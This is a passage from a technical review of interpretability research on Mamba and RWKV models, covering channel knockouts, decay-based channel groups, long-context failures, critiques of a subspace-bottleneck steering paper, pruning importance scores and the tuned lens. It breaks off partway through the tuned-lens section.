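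The edit to $W_o$ shows most clearly how a direction differs from a channel. The input to this matrix is the 5,120 inner channels after the gate, so the direction u that triggers the edit is a weighted combination of them. To edit a fact through a single channel, u would need to have only one nonzero entry, and the edit would change only one column of $W_o$. That change would take effect whenever the channel was active, so it could replace Macron's country without affecting Biden's only if the channel distinguished the two men. ROME does not limit u to one channel, so its success cannot show that any single channel distinguishes them.

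Patching could test this directly, because the indirect effect is as easy to compute for one inner channel as for a whole layer. Researchers could restore channels at the subject's last token, starting with those that have the largest individual effects, and count how many they need to recover, say, 80% of the full effect. Needing only a handful would suggest that particular channels carry the fact, while needing thousands would suggest a direction spread across them. Repeating the test after randomly rotating the channels would show whether recovering the effect takes fewer of the original channels than of random directions.

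A small set of components with a large effect may not be the only such set. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied how Mamba handles the start of a text and found two sets of Mamba-2 heads with similarly large effects, although they had only 13 of 254 heads in common. Single channels in Mamba-1 gave a clearer result, so Mamba-1 is the better model for such a search. For facts, Endy and colleagues began to narrow down the channels involved by cutting connections only in slowly or quickly decaying channels. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) instead identifies bottlenecks in subspaces of the activations and steers the model through them.

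## Can facts or failures be traced to particular groups of channels?

The knockouts described so far cut the connection between two tokens in every inner channel of a layer. Endy and colleagues also cut it in one third of the channels at a time, and found that the third with the slowest decay accounts for nearly all of the effect. This is the clearest link so far between a kind of channel and the recall of facts, though almost no studies have shown what a single channel represents. Attempts to trace Mamba's failures on long texts to a group of channels have produced conflicting explanations. A reported "bottleneck" in layer 20 of Mamba-130M covers most of the layer's width.

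### Slow and fast channels

An inner channel can carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt only if its memory lasts that long. At token k, slot n of channel e keeps a fraction $e^{\Delta_{k,e}A_{e,n}}$ of its content. Multiplying these fractions over all the tokens after j, up to t, gives the share that survives:

$$\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} e^{\Delta_{k,e}A_{e,n}} = \big(\bar a_{e,n}\big)^{\sum_{k=j+1}^{t}\Delta_{k,e}}, \qquad \bar a_{e,n} = e^{A_{e,n}}$$

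The base $\bar a_{e,n}$ is a learned constant between 0 and 1, while the exponent is the sum of the step sizes, which depends on the text. If that sum is 2, a slot with a base of 0.9 keeps 81% of its content and a slot with a base of 0.1 keeps 1%.

Endy and colleagues summed the bases of each channel's slots and ranked the channels by the total. They call the highest third "context-dependent" and the lowest third "context-independent", and leave out the middle third. In Mamba-2 all the channels in a head share one decay, so the ranking ranks whole heads.

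They then repeated the subject knockout in one group at a time, using the same windows of nine layers. In Mamba-2.8b, each group has about 1,707 channels per layer, or 15,360 across nine layers. When they cut the subject's connection to the last token only in the slow third of channels, the probability of the correct answer fell almost as much as when they cut it in all channels. Cutting it only in the fast third had little or no effect. The pattern held in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, including smaller versions of the first two.

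Part of this result follows from the definition of the groups. A fast channel has lost most of the subject's contribution by the end of the prompt, so its hidden-attention entry is already close to zero and removing it changes little. The results for the words of the relation fit this explanation. These words are closer to the last token, and the slow and fast thirds had similar effects for them. The definition does not guarantee, however, that the slow third would be enough to reproduce the full effect without the middle third.

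The ranking is also only a rough measure of memory because it ignores step sizes. For example, if two channels have a base of 0.5 but typical step sizes of 0.01 and 0.5, the first keeps 93% of its content after ten tokens and the second keeps 3%, yet both get the same score. In Mamba-1, all channels start training with the same decay rates, so their scores differ only because training changed those rates. Mamba-2 draws each head's starting rate at random, so its scores also depend on those starting values.

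Showing that the group plays a role does not show what any one channel does. The probability would fall by the same amount whether three of the 15,360 channels carried the subject's identity or every channel carried a small part of it. The knockout also does not distinguish a channel that represents "Beats Music" from one that represents companies in general.

Endy and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational, but cutting a connection is an intervention and does show that the model uses it. The role of decay is less certain, because slow channels may differ from fast ones in other ways, such as the size of their outputs. Cutting a random third of the channels, or a fast third with equally large outputs, would help show whether decay or another difference is responsible. The researchers also warn that a knockout puts the model in an unnatural state and affects many channels and neighbouring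 layers at once. A knockout cannot show what information passes through a connection, or what the gate and the convolution contribute.

### Do slow channels explain failures on long texts?

Mamba often performs badly on texts much longer than those it saw in training. Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, traced this to channels with long memories. They ranked channels by the share of their content that survives a text of the training length L, averaged over the N slots:

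$$R_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\exp\Big(A_{e,n}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Delta_{k,e}\Big)$$

This score includes the step sizes, unlike the one in the knockout study. A channel is "global" if $R_e$ exceeds a threshold θ and "local" otherwise. In Mamba-130M, which was trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, the hidden attention of some channels reached across all 2,000 tokens but not across 16,000. Decay compounds, so a channel that keeps 37% of its content over 2,000 tokens keeps only about 0.03% over 16,000.

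Their remedy changes only the global channels, where it makes tokens with small step sizes leave the state unchanged. The step-size cut-off is set so that the total decay over the long text matches the decay over a training text. Without retraining, this raised the average score on LongBench-E, a collection of long-text tasks, from 8.4% to 17.3% in Mamba-1.4B and from 8.2% to 17.3% in Mamba2-1.3B. DeciMamba, an earlier method that drops tokens across all channels, reached 13.4% in Mamba-1.4B.

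The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Ye, Xia and colleagues chose θ for each model by its score on LongBench-E, which is also one of their test sets, and the best value for Mamba-1.4B was $10^{-30}$. A channel that loses half its content about every 20 tokens nearly meets that threshold, so the "global" group in that model includes channels with quite short memories. In Mamba2-1.3B the best θ was 0.05, which requires a half-life of about 460 tokens. Lowering it to 0.00001 added more heads to the global group and reduced the average score from 17.3% to 14.9%, still far above the unmodified model's 8.2%. The choice of group therefore seems to matter, but a looser choice keeps much of the gain. Filtering the same tokens in the local channels alone would be a more direct test.

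*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the opposite explanation, that Mamba-2 forgets too little. In layer 38 of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. As more tokens enter the state, their contributions overlap, and the model loses access even to recent tokens. Chen and colleagues multiplied the decay factor by 0.9999 at every token, which reduces a memory's strength by a further 55% over 8,000 tokens. They also multiplied the write vector B by 0.75. Together, these changes improved predictions on long texts but made them somewhat worse on short ones.

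Both explanations can hold if some heads forget too much and others too little. Both remedies also reduce how much the model writes to its memory. LongMamba's filter stops the chosen tokens from decaying the state and from adding to it, so it could work by preventing overload. Preventing those tokens from decaying the state while still letting them write to it would show which of the two effects matters.

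Chen and colleagues come closer to individual channels by examining one head in layer 38 whose state grows sharply beyond the training length. On a prompt made only of line breaks, a few outlier channels accounted for most of the growth, while the others stayed fairly stable. They did not intervene on those channels, so the outliers might be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives some reason to think so, because it finds that the size of the state alone is not the problem, though it also traces changes in the state beyond the training length to specific layers and heads. Starting each training text from the final state of another text let Mamba-2 handle longer texts, even though its state was then larger at almost every position. After reviewing several such accounts, *Probing Length Generalization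 in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) concludes that the underlying causes remain unclear.

### What is an "activation subspace"?

Vamshi Sunku Mohan and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They argue that Mamba forces information through a few "activation subspaces", and that amplifying these improves the model. Their method first averages the hidden attention into a single table of token-to-token weights. From this it derives one weight $\tilde w_t$ between 0 and 1 for each token, and uses the weights to add up the hidden states of a layer:

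$$u = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde w_t\,h_t$$

In linear algebra, a subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a plane through the origin. The formula gives a single vector u with one entry per coordinate of $h_t$, and it never mixes coordinates. If a coordinate has the values 2, 4 and 6 at three tokens with weights 0, 0.5 and 1, its entry in u is 8.

The appendix confirms that the "subspaces" are single coordinates, which it lists by number from 0 to 767. It reports that 668 of them passed the selection, or 87% of the width. However, one row with a stated count of 27 contains 127 numbers, and correcting that count brings the total to all 768 coordinates.

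It is less certain which coordinates these are. Sunku Mohan and colleagues say they recorded activations from the recurrent part of the layer, but in Mamba-130M that part has 1,536 inner channels. A vector of 768 numbers is the size of the residual stream, or of the output a block adds to it. If the intervention is applied there, it changes coordinates that Mamba's architecture does not single out.

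The selection has two stages. The first keeps the coordinates whose entries in u vary most across texts, with a threshold of 0.01. Sunku Mohan and colleagues call these "delta-sensitive", after the step size Δ, although high variance does not show that a coordinate depends on Δ. The second sets each coordinate to zero, one at a time, and measures how often the model predicts the next token correctly. Accuracy fell by more than 2% for 435 coordinates and changed by less than 2% for another 155. The steered model multiplies the first group by 5 and the second by 2, so it scales 590 of the 768 coordinates, or 77%.

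An autoencoder in the same study compresses the 768 numbers to 460 and then to 230, whereas the SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on the same size of Mamba expanded them to 24,576. A second step learns a dictionary of 512 entries for the 230 compressed values, which is still fewer than the original 768. Such a dictionary cannot give separate entries to more features than the layer has dimensions, and doing so is the main reason to use an SAE when one expects superposition.

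### Is layer 20 a bottleneck?

Sunku Mohan and colleagues chose layer 20 of Mamba-130M's 24 layers because of its entropy. They used stochastic parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into components of which only a few should matter for any one input. The entropy of a set of shares $p_i$ is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Low entropy means that a few components dominate. Four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while one share of 97% and three of 1% have 0.17. Average entropy was 1.04 in layers 0 to 18 and 1.02 in layer 19, then rose to 1.19 in layer 20 and fell to 0.92 in layer 21. Effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a layer uses, also peaked in layer 20.

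By these measures, layer 20 spreads its activity more widely than its neighbours, which is the opposite of what a bottleneck would do. Sunku Mohan and colleagues write "Low entropy = bottleneck" in their conference slides, but they identify the bottleneck by a peak in entropy. They report a similar layer at 83% to 90% of the depth in five sizes of Mamba. Subject information reaches the last token earlier, at about 70% of the depth.

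They attribute the bottleneck mainly to the bias $b_e$ in the formula for the step size, and report that removing it in layer 20 changes 45% of the model's predictions. Mamba-130M has 1,536 of these biases per layer, one for each inner channel, so removing them is another intervention on a whole layer. It can drastically change how much each channel retains. For example, if the bias makes the input to softplus −4.6, the step size is 0.01, and removing the bias raises the step size to 0.69. A channel with a decay rate of −1 would then keep half its content at each token instead of 99%. The result shows that the model needs suitable step sizes, but not that information has to pass through a few channels.

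Setting the layer's activations to zero raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0%. Setting only the selected coordinates to zero raised it to 78.0%, even though the researchers had selected 435 of them because removing any one lowered accuracy. The effects of removing individual coordinates can interact, but the model is unlikely to get information it needs through a group of coordinates that it performs better without. Sunku Mohan and colleagues suggest that the layer concentrates information in a harmful way, so that both removing and amplifying the layer can help, but under that explanation nearly any result would count as evidence of a bottleneck.

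### Does scaling the selected coordinates help?

In the conference abstract, Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% across five models and six benchmarks. The latest version of the paper gives the same average for seven models. That version reports an average gain of 23.32% for Mamba-130M, but a largest gain of only 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. An average cannot exceed the largest gain, so these figures must use different scales or one must be wrong.

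The control experiment, also on IFEval, shows no gain at all:

| What the intervention scales | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.5 |
| Selected coordinates in layer 20 | 72.5 |
| Random coordinates in layer 20 | 67.0 |
| All coordinates in layer 20 equally | 61.5 |
| Low-variance coordinates in layer 20 | 46.5 |
| High-variance coordinates in layer 20 | 33.5 |

Steering in layers 18, 19, 21 and 22 gave accuracies between 59% and 69%. Steering the selected coordinates therefore harms accuracy less than the alternatives do, but the unmodified model is just as accurate. The random control is also hard to interpret. If it used 668 coordinates, it would share about 581 with the selected group on average, so the two interventions would be nearly the same. If it used fewer, a difference in accuracy could come from the number of coordinates rather than from which ones were chosen. All the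 accuracies are multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with 200 test items, and each would then have a standard error of about 3 points.

The search for the best scaling factor also suggests noise. Accuracy on the Pile was 47.0% for the unmodified model, 43.0% with a factor of 1.5, 47.4% with 2, 46.0% with 3 and 48.5% with 5. There is no obvious reason why a factor of 1.5 should do more harm than 2 or 3. If the test varies by a few points from run to run, the 1.5-point gain with a factor of 5 could be chance.

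The paper's long-text results also provide little evidence about the failures that LongMamba addresses. Sunku Mohan and colleagues used 1,000 tokens for the retrieval benchmark RULER, cut the texts of LongBench v2 to 256 tokens and used sequences of 100 for a third benchmark. Mamba was trained on longer texts than any of these. Steering raised Mamba-130M's score for finding an item in a text from 84% to 92%. This may be a real improvement in retrieval, but it is not evidence about memory beyond the training length.

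To test the bottleneck further, the researchers redesigned the model and trained it from scratch. The new model, Stable-Mamba, has three parallel recurrences with different decay rates in each layer, new gates, sparse attention in some layers, and changes to its compression, gradients and residual connections. It raised the average RULER score at 130 million parameters from 72.6% to 81.7%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the changes separately. The sparse attention alone could explain the better retrieval, so the gain cannot confirm that layer 20 caused the original problem.

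### Did the perturbation find facts?

Sunku Mohan and colleagues also perturbed the selected coordinates while Mamba processed factual prompts, and did the same in GPT-2 Small. Perplexity rose for all nine relations in Mamba. A selection shows how much the effect varied:

| Relation | Mamba before | Mamba after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 40.2 | 231.1 | 121.3 | 79.1 |
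| Original network of a programme | 44.6 | 220.4 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| Diplomatic relation | 15.4 | 52.4 | 31.3 | 24.8 |
| Country of origin | 125.8 | 286.8 | 138.6 | 168.6 |
| Continent | 35.2 | 51.5 | 66.1 | 36.5 |

The paper summarises the effect in Mamba as a 394.1% increase in perplexity, which is the figure for only one relation, the original network of a programme. Across relations, the increases range from 46% for continents to 475% for capitals, with a median of 128%. GPT-2's perplexity fell for seven of the nine relations, by as much as 45%, so it is not quite as stable as the paper suggests.

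A large increase is weak evidence that the coordinates store facts. Disturbing most of a layer's coordinates is likely to make any text harder to predict, and the comparison doesn't include ordinary text or a random group of coordinates of the same size. Mamba may also be more sensitive to disturbance in general. In another test, Sunku Mohan and colleagues found that small changes in hidden states affected Mamba's output more than four times as strongly as GPT-2's.

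The paper's appendix tests more directly whether different facts have different coordinates. For each of several facts, it identifies a set of "knowledge subspaces" in each layer, then counts how many coordinates two facts' sets share. In layer 0 of Mamba, two facts with the same relation shared 744 of the 768 coordinates on average, and two facts with different relations shared 749. In the last layer, the averages were 483 and 468. These sets are too large and too similar to distinguish one fact from another. GPT-2's sets were much smaller by its last layer, where the averages were 76 and 60. The overlap in Mamba is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the model stores knowledge in overlapping subspaces, but the sets are too large to fit its description of those subspaces as relatively few.

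### Has anyone found the meaning of a single channel?

No published study seems to have given a single channel in Mamba or RWKV a specific meaning and then tested it. Jiang and Zhang's work on how Mamba-1 handles the start of a text comes closest, because it finds single channels that have a causal role. Most other work on individual channels describes their numerical behaviour. For instance, Ye, Xia and colleagues plot five channels from layer 12 of Mamba-130M to show how far back each one reaches, but don't examine which words or topics activate them.

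Researchers can also pick out channels by their unusually large activations. *Mamba-PTQ* (2024), a study of storing Mamba's numbers at lower precision, found that these outliers make up less than 1% of the channels at the model's largest matrices. It links them to drops in average accuracy of 12.61% in Mamba-130M and 17.49% in Mamba-2.8b, so they seem to matter a good deal. But a channel can matter because it sets the scale of other activations, even if it represents nothing a reader would recognise in the text.

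Sunku Mohan and colleagues count coordinates that respond reliably to one token, such as "the" or "apple", or to a phrase such as "in the end". The counts are highest in the early layers of small Mamba models and shift towards the middle layers in larger ones. They do not follow up individual examples with interventions. They also link a token's position to coordinates 128, 256, 384, 512 and 640. This even spacing more likely comes from the analysis than from the model, because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect training to place related ones exactly 128 apart.

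Peng and colleagues plotted the decay of every time-mixing channel in a 169-million-parameter RWKV-4 model. Many channels in the first layer lose information almost immediately, while several in the last layers lose hardly any. They suggest that the fast-decaying channels help with tasks such as parsing, but did not test this. They also note that the pattern comes partly from how they initialised the decays. In a 430-million-parameter model, they traced a fact about the Eiffel Tower by layer and token position, but not by channel.

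*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) scaled RWKV's decays throughout the model. With the learned decays, time mixing concentrates its weight on a few tokens starting halfway through the network. With no decay, this starts after 17% of the layers, and with heavy decay it never starts. Decay therefore causally affects which tokens the model draws on, but the experiment doesn't show which channels are responsible because it changed them all at once.

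The slow third that Endy and colleagues identified is a natural place to look for a channel with a specific meaning. Researchers could split the group in half, repeat the subject knockout on each half, and continue with the half whose knockout has the larger effect. If one channel carried most of the information, about 14 rounds would reduce 15,360 candidates to one. They could then collect texts that activate it, guess what it represents, and swap its value between two subjects to see whether the answer changes as predicted. If many channels carried overlapping copies of the information, the search would stall early because the model could still answer correctly using the half that remained.

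## What does pruning show about the importance of channels?

Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. Engineers usually give every part an importance score and delete the lowest-scoring parts, so pruning is also a large-scale knockout experiment. In Mamba, it shows that some state indices matter far more than others, and that removing state indices usually harms a model less than removing inner channels. Pruning does not show that an important channel has a meaning of its own.

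### How does pruning turn importance into a number?

The most direct measure of a part's importance is how much the model's loss changes when that part is removed. *Mamba-Shedder* (Muñoz, Yuan and Jain, 2025) removes each candidate in turn and measures perplexity on sample texts. It then deletes the candidate whose removal gives the lowest perplexity and repeats the process on the smaller model. This is practical for the 64 blocks of Mamba-2.8b, but the model also has 64 × 5,120 = 327,680 inner channels, and each would need its own run over the sample texts.

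Gradients give a cheaper estimate. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight w, setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −gw. Groot, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CleanUMamba*, add this up over the set S of weights that belong to a channel, in one of two ways:

$$I_S=\sum_{s\in S}|g_s w_s| \qquad\text{or}\qquad I_S=\sum_{s\in S}(g_s w_s)^2$$

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is crude for a change as large as a deletion. Groot and colleagues periodically corrected it by removing a fifth of a layer's channels and measuring how much the loss rose. *SparseSSM* (Tuo and Wang, 2025) uses the curvature H of the loss instead of its slope, scoring a weight w as ½Hw², because slopes are close to zero in a fully trained model.

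A third kind of score measures the size of a unit's contribution to the layer's output and needs no gradients. *Efficient Hybrid Language Model Compression through Group-Aware SSM Pruning* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) also tests a variant called FLAP, which multiplies a channel's variance by the squared length of its column in the next matrix. A channel that always equals 10 may contribute a lot to the output, but FLAP scores it zero because its value never varies and a constant could replace it.

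### Removing blocks and recurrences

Muñoz and colleagues compared deleting whole Mamba blocks with deleting only the recurrence, which leaves a block's matrices and convolution in place. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, without retraining. Zamba2 is a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention with 54 Mamba blocks, and the other two models have 64 each.

| Removed | Mamba-2.8b | Mamba2-2.7B | Zamba2-2.7B |
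|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.9 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| 7 whole blocks | 57.7 | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| 14 whole blocks | 53.8 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| 16 recurrences | 49.8 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| 24 recurrences | 44.1 | 55.5 | 64.7 |

Average scores make many recurrences in Mamba-2 look dispensable, even though removing them can greatly reduce performance on particular tests. Removing 24 recurrences from Mamba2-2.7B lowered its score only from 66.6 to 65.8 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a short passage. Its score fell from 69.7 to 43.4 on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict a word from its wider context.

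Even two general measures can rank the same two kinds of pruning differently. Removing ten recurrences from Falcon-Mamba left it with slightly lower accuracy than removing ten whole blocks (65.4% against 66.4%), but removing the blocks left it with worse perplexity (4.97 against 4.24).

In Zamba2, Muñoz and colleagues also removed channels from the MLPs. At a reduction of about 10%, accuracy was 64.5% when they deleted only whole components and 66.3% when they also removed MLP channels. However, the algorithm compares MLPs with one another without ranking the channels inside them, and it always cuts the last channels in an MLP's list.

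### State indices

The most detailed account of ranking units inside the recurrence is *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, July 2026), which describes compressing Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA hybrid with 120.7 billion parameters and 40 Mamba-2 layers. It reports cutting the model's "SSM channels" from 128 to 96. These are state indices, not inner channels. Each layer's heads form eight groups, and the heads in a group share the vectors B and C, which have 128 entries each.

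With $\gamma_{t,e}$ for the gate's value at inner channel e, the gated output of the recurrence is a sum with one term per state index:

$$y_{t,e}\,\gamma_{t,e}=\sum_{n=1}^{128}u^{(n)}_{t,e}, \qquad u^{(n)}_{t,e}=C_{t,n}\,h_{t,e,n}\,\gamma_{t,e}$$

This is the last point at which the output splits exactly into a contribution from each index, because the normalisation that follows depends on all the indices together. The importance of index n is the average of $|u^{(n)}_{t,e}|$ over all the heads in its group and over 67 million tokens of validation text. An index that contributes 3 at one token and −1 at another scores 2, because the absolute value stops the two from cancelling. Bercovich and colleagues kept the 96 highest-scoring indices in each group, or 768 of the 1,024 in a layer.

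Before any retraining, the model averaged 68.8 on seven benchmarks when the lowest-ranked quarter of indices was removed, and 7.4 when a random quarter was removed. The unpruned model averages about 70, so the lowest-ranked quarter contributed very little, while the random quarter included indices that were essential to the model's performance.

Bercovich and colleagues then used distillation, which trains the pruned model to reproduce the original's output probabilities. After distillation, the ranking beat random choice only when they removed most of the indices. A state index can therefore be essential to the trained model even if other parts of the model could learn to perform the same function.

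Tuo and Wang studied Mamba-1, which stores the logarithm of the size of each slot's decay rate, $\ell_{e,n}=\log|A_{e,n}|$. Their curvature score simplifies to

$$I_{e,n}\propto \ell_{e,n}^2\sum_t h_{t-1,e,n}^2$$

Low scores clustered in certain state indices. Removing half of the indices from Mamba-370M lowered average accuracy on five tests from 47.5% to 46.3% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.3 to 18.1. Choosing the indices by the size of the stored weights alone lowered accuracy to 38.0% and raised perplexity to 117.

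The clustering may come partly from the formula. Mamba's first state index starts training with a decay rate of −1, and the logarithm of that rate's magnitude is zero, so its score starts at zero however much the model uses it. The score also leaves out the read weight C, so it depends on the arbitrary scale of each slot's contents. The product of C and h, which Bercovich and colleagues use, doesn't depend on that scale.

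Tuo and Wang's best-known result is that setting half of the recurrence's individual weights to zero barely lowers accuracy (from 47.49% to 47.47%). These weights are stored as logarithms, so a slot whose weight is set to zero still works, with a decay rate of −1. The result shows that many slots don't need their own decay rate, not that the model could do without half of its memory.

*PerfMamba* (Al Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues, 2025) ranked the state indices of Mamba2-130M by their average step size and removed up to 30% of them, with an average accuracy loss of 0.7%. The ranking is hard to interpret because all the state indices in a standard Mamba-2 head share one step size. A small step size also means slow decay, so the method treats states with long memory as inactive. The knockout results suggest removing fast-decaying channels first, which nobody appears to have tried.

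### Inner channels

The most useful comparison is in *On Pruning State-Space LLMs* (2025), where Ghattas, Hassid and Schwartz removed both kinds of unit from the same models. They used a gradient score to choose which units to remove from four models with Mamba-2 layers, three of which also have MLPs. The table shows average accuracy on six tests, with accuracy after fine-tuning in brackets. Guessing would give about 0.29.

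| Model | Unpruned | Half of the state indices removed | A quarter of the inner channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Mamba-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.54 (0.58) | 0.40 (0.54) |
| Smol-Mamba-1.9B | 0.61 | 0.47 (0.59) | 0.29 (0.30) |
| Hybrid-Llama3-Mamba2-3B | 0.64 | 0.29 (0.30) | 0.30 (0.32) |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | 0.60 | 0.47 (0.48) | 0.29 (0.30) |

In three of the four models, removing a quarter of the inner channels did much more damage than removing half of the state indices. The number of parameters removed doesn't explain this difference. In Mamba-2-2.7B, cutting inner channels removed 24% of the Mamba layers' parameters, while cutting state indices removed only 1%. In Smol-Mamba, cutting inner channels removed only 5%, compared with 25% for state indices, but still did more damage. Ghattas and colleagues point out that removing inner channels also removes parts of the output matrix, which they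 found especially sensitive.

Removing state indices can also hurt performance, much more on some tasks than on others. Removing half of them lowered Mamba-2-2.7B's score from 0.70 to 0.32 on LAMBADA, but only from 0.76 to 0.69 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Muñoz and colleagues found a similarly uneven loss across tasks after removing whole recurrences.

Taghibakhshi and colleagues pruned Nemotron-H 8B, a hybrid whose Mamba-2 layers have 128 heads of 64 channels each. Removing whole heads reduced accuracy less than removing channels within the heads. But their method removes the same channel number from every head, even though channel 7 in one head has no particular relation to channel 7 in another. It therefore removes a valuable channel if the channels with the same number in other heads contribute little, which probably makes removing channels look more harmful than it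 is.

Their experiments also show how much a ranking depends on the score used. Cutting the number of heads from 128 to 96 raised the loss from 1.17 to 2.15 when they ranked heads by activation size, and to 4.59 when they used FLAP. For MLP neurons, FLAP worked better. When they pruned several kinds of unit at once, the two scores gave losses of 3.69 and 5.85, but both models reached 1.38 after distillation.

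Groot and colleagues shrank a speech-denoising network with three Mamba blocks from 41.4 to 6.0 million parameters. After fine-tuning, its intelligibility score fell only from 97.2% to 96.9%. Since they also removed channels from the network's convolutional layers, the result is weak evidence about the importance of Mamba's channels in particular.

### Single weights, and neurons in RWKV

*Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that about 20% of Mamba's parameters account for 80% of the total importance. Each weight's importance score is its size multiplied by the size of its gradient. Because the scores are for individual weights, this result could hold even if every channel were equally important. Suppose every channel has five weights with scores of 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A fifth of the weights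 then account for 80% of the total, but every channel has the same total score of 20.

The paper is also inconsistent about which weights matter most. It calls the recurrence's parameters more critical than the large projection matrices, but removing half of the recurrence's parameters raised perplexity only from 19.8 to 20.2, while removing half of the projection weights raised it to 21.8. Tuo and Wang also found that the input and output projections were the most sensitive of the linear layers they pruned.

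No published study appears to rank RWKV's channels and remove the least important ones. The closest is *RWKV-edge* (2024), which predicts the channel-mixing neurons that each token needs and loads only those into memory. It removes no neurons permanently, so a neuron skipped for one token can still be loaded for the next. The kind of predictor that works well for transformers either missed too many active neurons or loaded too many inactive ones, possibly because RWKV's neurons are active more often.

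### Does unequal importance mean that channels are meaningful?

If a few channels do most of the work, it is tempting to conclude that the model has organised its computation around them. But inequality depends on the choice of basis. Suppose two uncorrelated channels a and b have variances of 9 and 1, so that a accounts for 90% of the total. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

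$$p=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad q=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p)=\mathrm{Var}(q)=\frac{9+1}{2}=5$$

The information is the same, but p and q are now equally important and have a correlation of 0.8. Conversely, a suitable rotation makes two equally important but correlated channels unequal. Almost any set of activations therefore has a basis in which some coordinates are more important than others, and the basis that shows this most strongly need not be the channels.

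A natural control is to repeat the pruning along randomly rotated axes, but this is informative only where the rotation itself leaves the model's output unchanged. In Mamba-2, one could rotate B and C together after their activation function without changing the output. Repeating the ranking by Bercovich and colleagues in that rotated basis would show whether a quarter of the directions still contribute almost nothing. Rotating the inner channels before the convolution would change what the model computes even before any pruning, so the extra damage would not be evidence about the channels. The control works after the gate in Mamba-1, because the next operation on the inner channels is multiplication by a matrix. Even if the original axes did better than random ones, this would show only that training had favoured them, for instance by giving them different scales, and not what any of them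 represents.

Low importance is just as ambiguous. If two channels carry the same signal and the next layer needs only one of them, the signal is lost only when both are removed. Testing one channel at a time would therefore make both look useless, while a contribution score could rate both highly. *Graph-Guided Adaptive Channel Elimination for KV Cache Compression* (2026) similarly argues that scoring channels independently when pruning transformers ignores their covariance and leads to a poor selection. Bercovich and colleagues dealt with interactions between layers by pruning in three rounds and recomputing the scores after each, which raised the average benchmark score from 68.48 with a single round to 69.05.

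Averages also understate the importance of channels that are rarely active. A channel that contributes 100 at one token in 10,000 and nothing elsewhere has an average contribution of 0.01, a fifth of the average for a channel that contributes 0.05 at every token. The rarely active channel ranks lower even if it responds to a single chemical compound and the other responds to nothing recognisable.

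A channel can even score as important because it mixes many features instead of representing one. If 200 independent features with a variance of 1 each add a tenth of their strength to the same channel, the channel's variance is 200 × 0.1² = 2, twice that of a channel devoted entirely to one such feature. If the two channels had equally large output weights, a pruning method based on variance would keep the mixed channel and delete the single-feature one.

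Selective damage would be better evidence that a channel has a specific meaning. If a channel represents a particular topic, removing it should harm predictions about that topic and have little effect on most others. The contribution score could help find candidate channels, because it starts as a separate value for each token, and the texts with the largest values might share a subject. Averaging these values over 67 million tokens discards that information.

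## Do the tuned lens, activation steering and probes work on Mamba and RWKV?

The tuned lens, activation steering and probes largely work on Mamba and RWKV. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied these methods, which were designed for transformers, to recurrent models with almost no changes, and found that they worked about as well as on transformers of similar size. Experiments from 2026 extend this to Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and hybrid models, and find that some information is easier to read from the recurrent state than from the residual stream. All of these methods look for directions, but Paulo and colleagues never compared a direction with a single channel, so the methods' success doesn't settle which unit is better for analysing these models.

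They also didn't use the same models throughout, and RWKV is missing from one of the three tests:

| Method | Mamba | RWKV | Transformer for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | Mamba-1 with 790M, 1.4B and 2.8B parameters | RWKV-4 3B | Pythia |
| Steering | Mamba-1 2.8B | RWKV-5 7B | BTLM 3B and Llama 2 7B |
| Probes | Mamba-1 2.8B | not tested | BTLM 3B |

The steering and probe experiments used a version of Mamba trained on SlimPajama, the text collection also used to train BTLM, so those two models are a close match. RWKV-5 and Llama 2 differ in much more than architecture.

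### Decoding a prediction partway through

Write $x^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream before layer ℓ and $F_\ell$ for what that layer adds to it. After the last of L layers, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The final scores are therefore

$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big[x^{(\ell)}+\sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1}F_k(x^{(k)})\Big]W_U$$

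The logit lens drops the sum, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{(\ell)})=\mathrm{Norm}[x^{(\ell)}]\,W_U$$

This gives a guess at the next token from any layer, but often a poor one, because a middle layer may represent the prediction in different directions from the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for that with a translator, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

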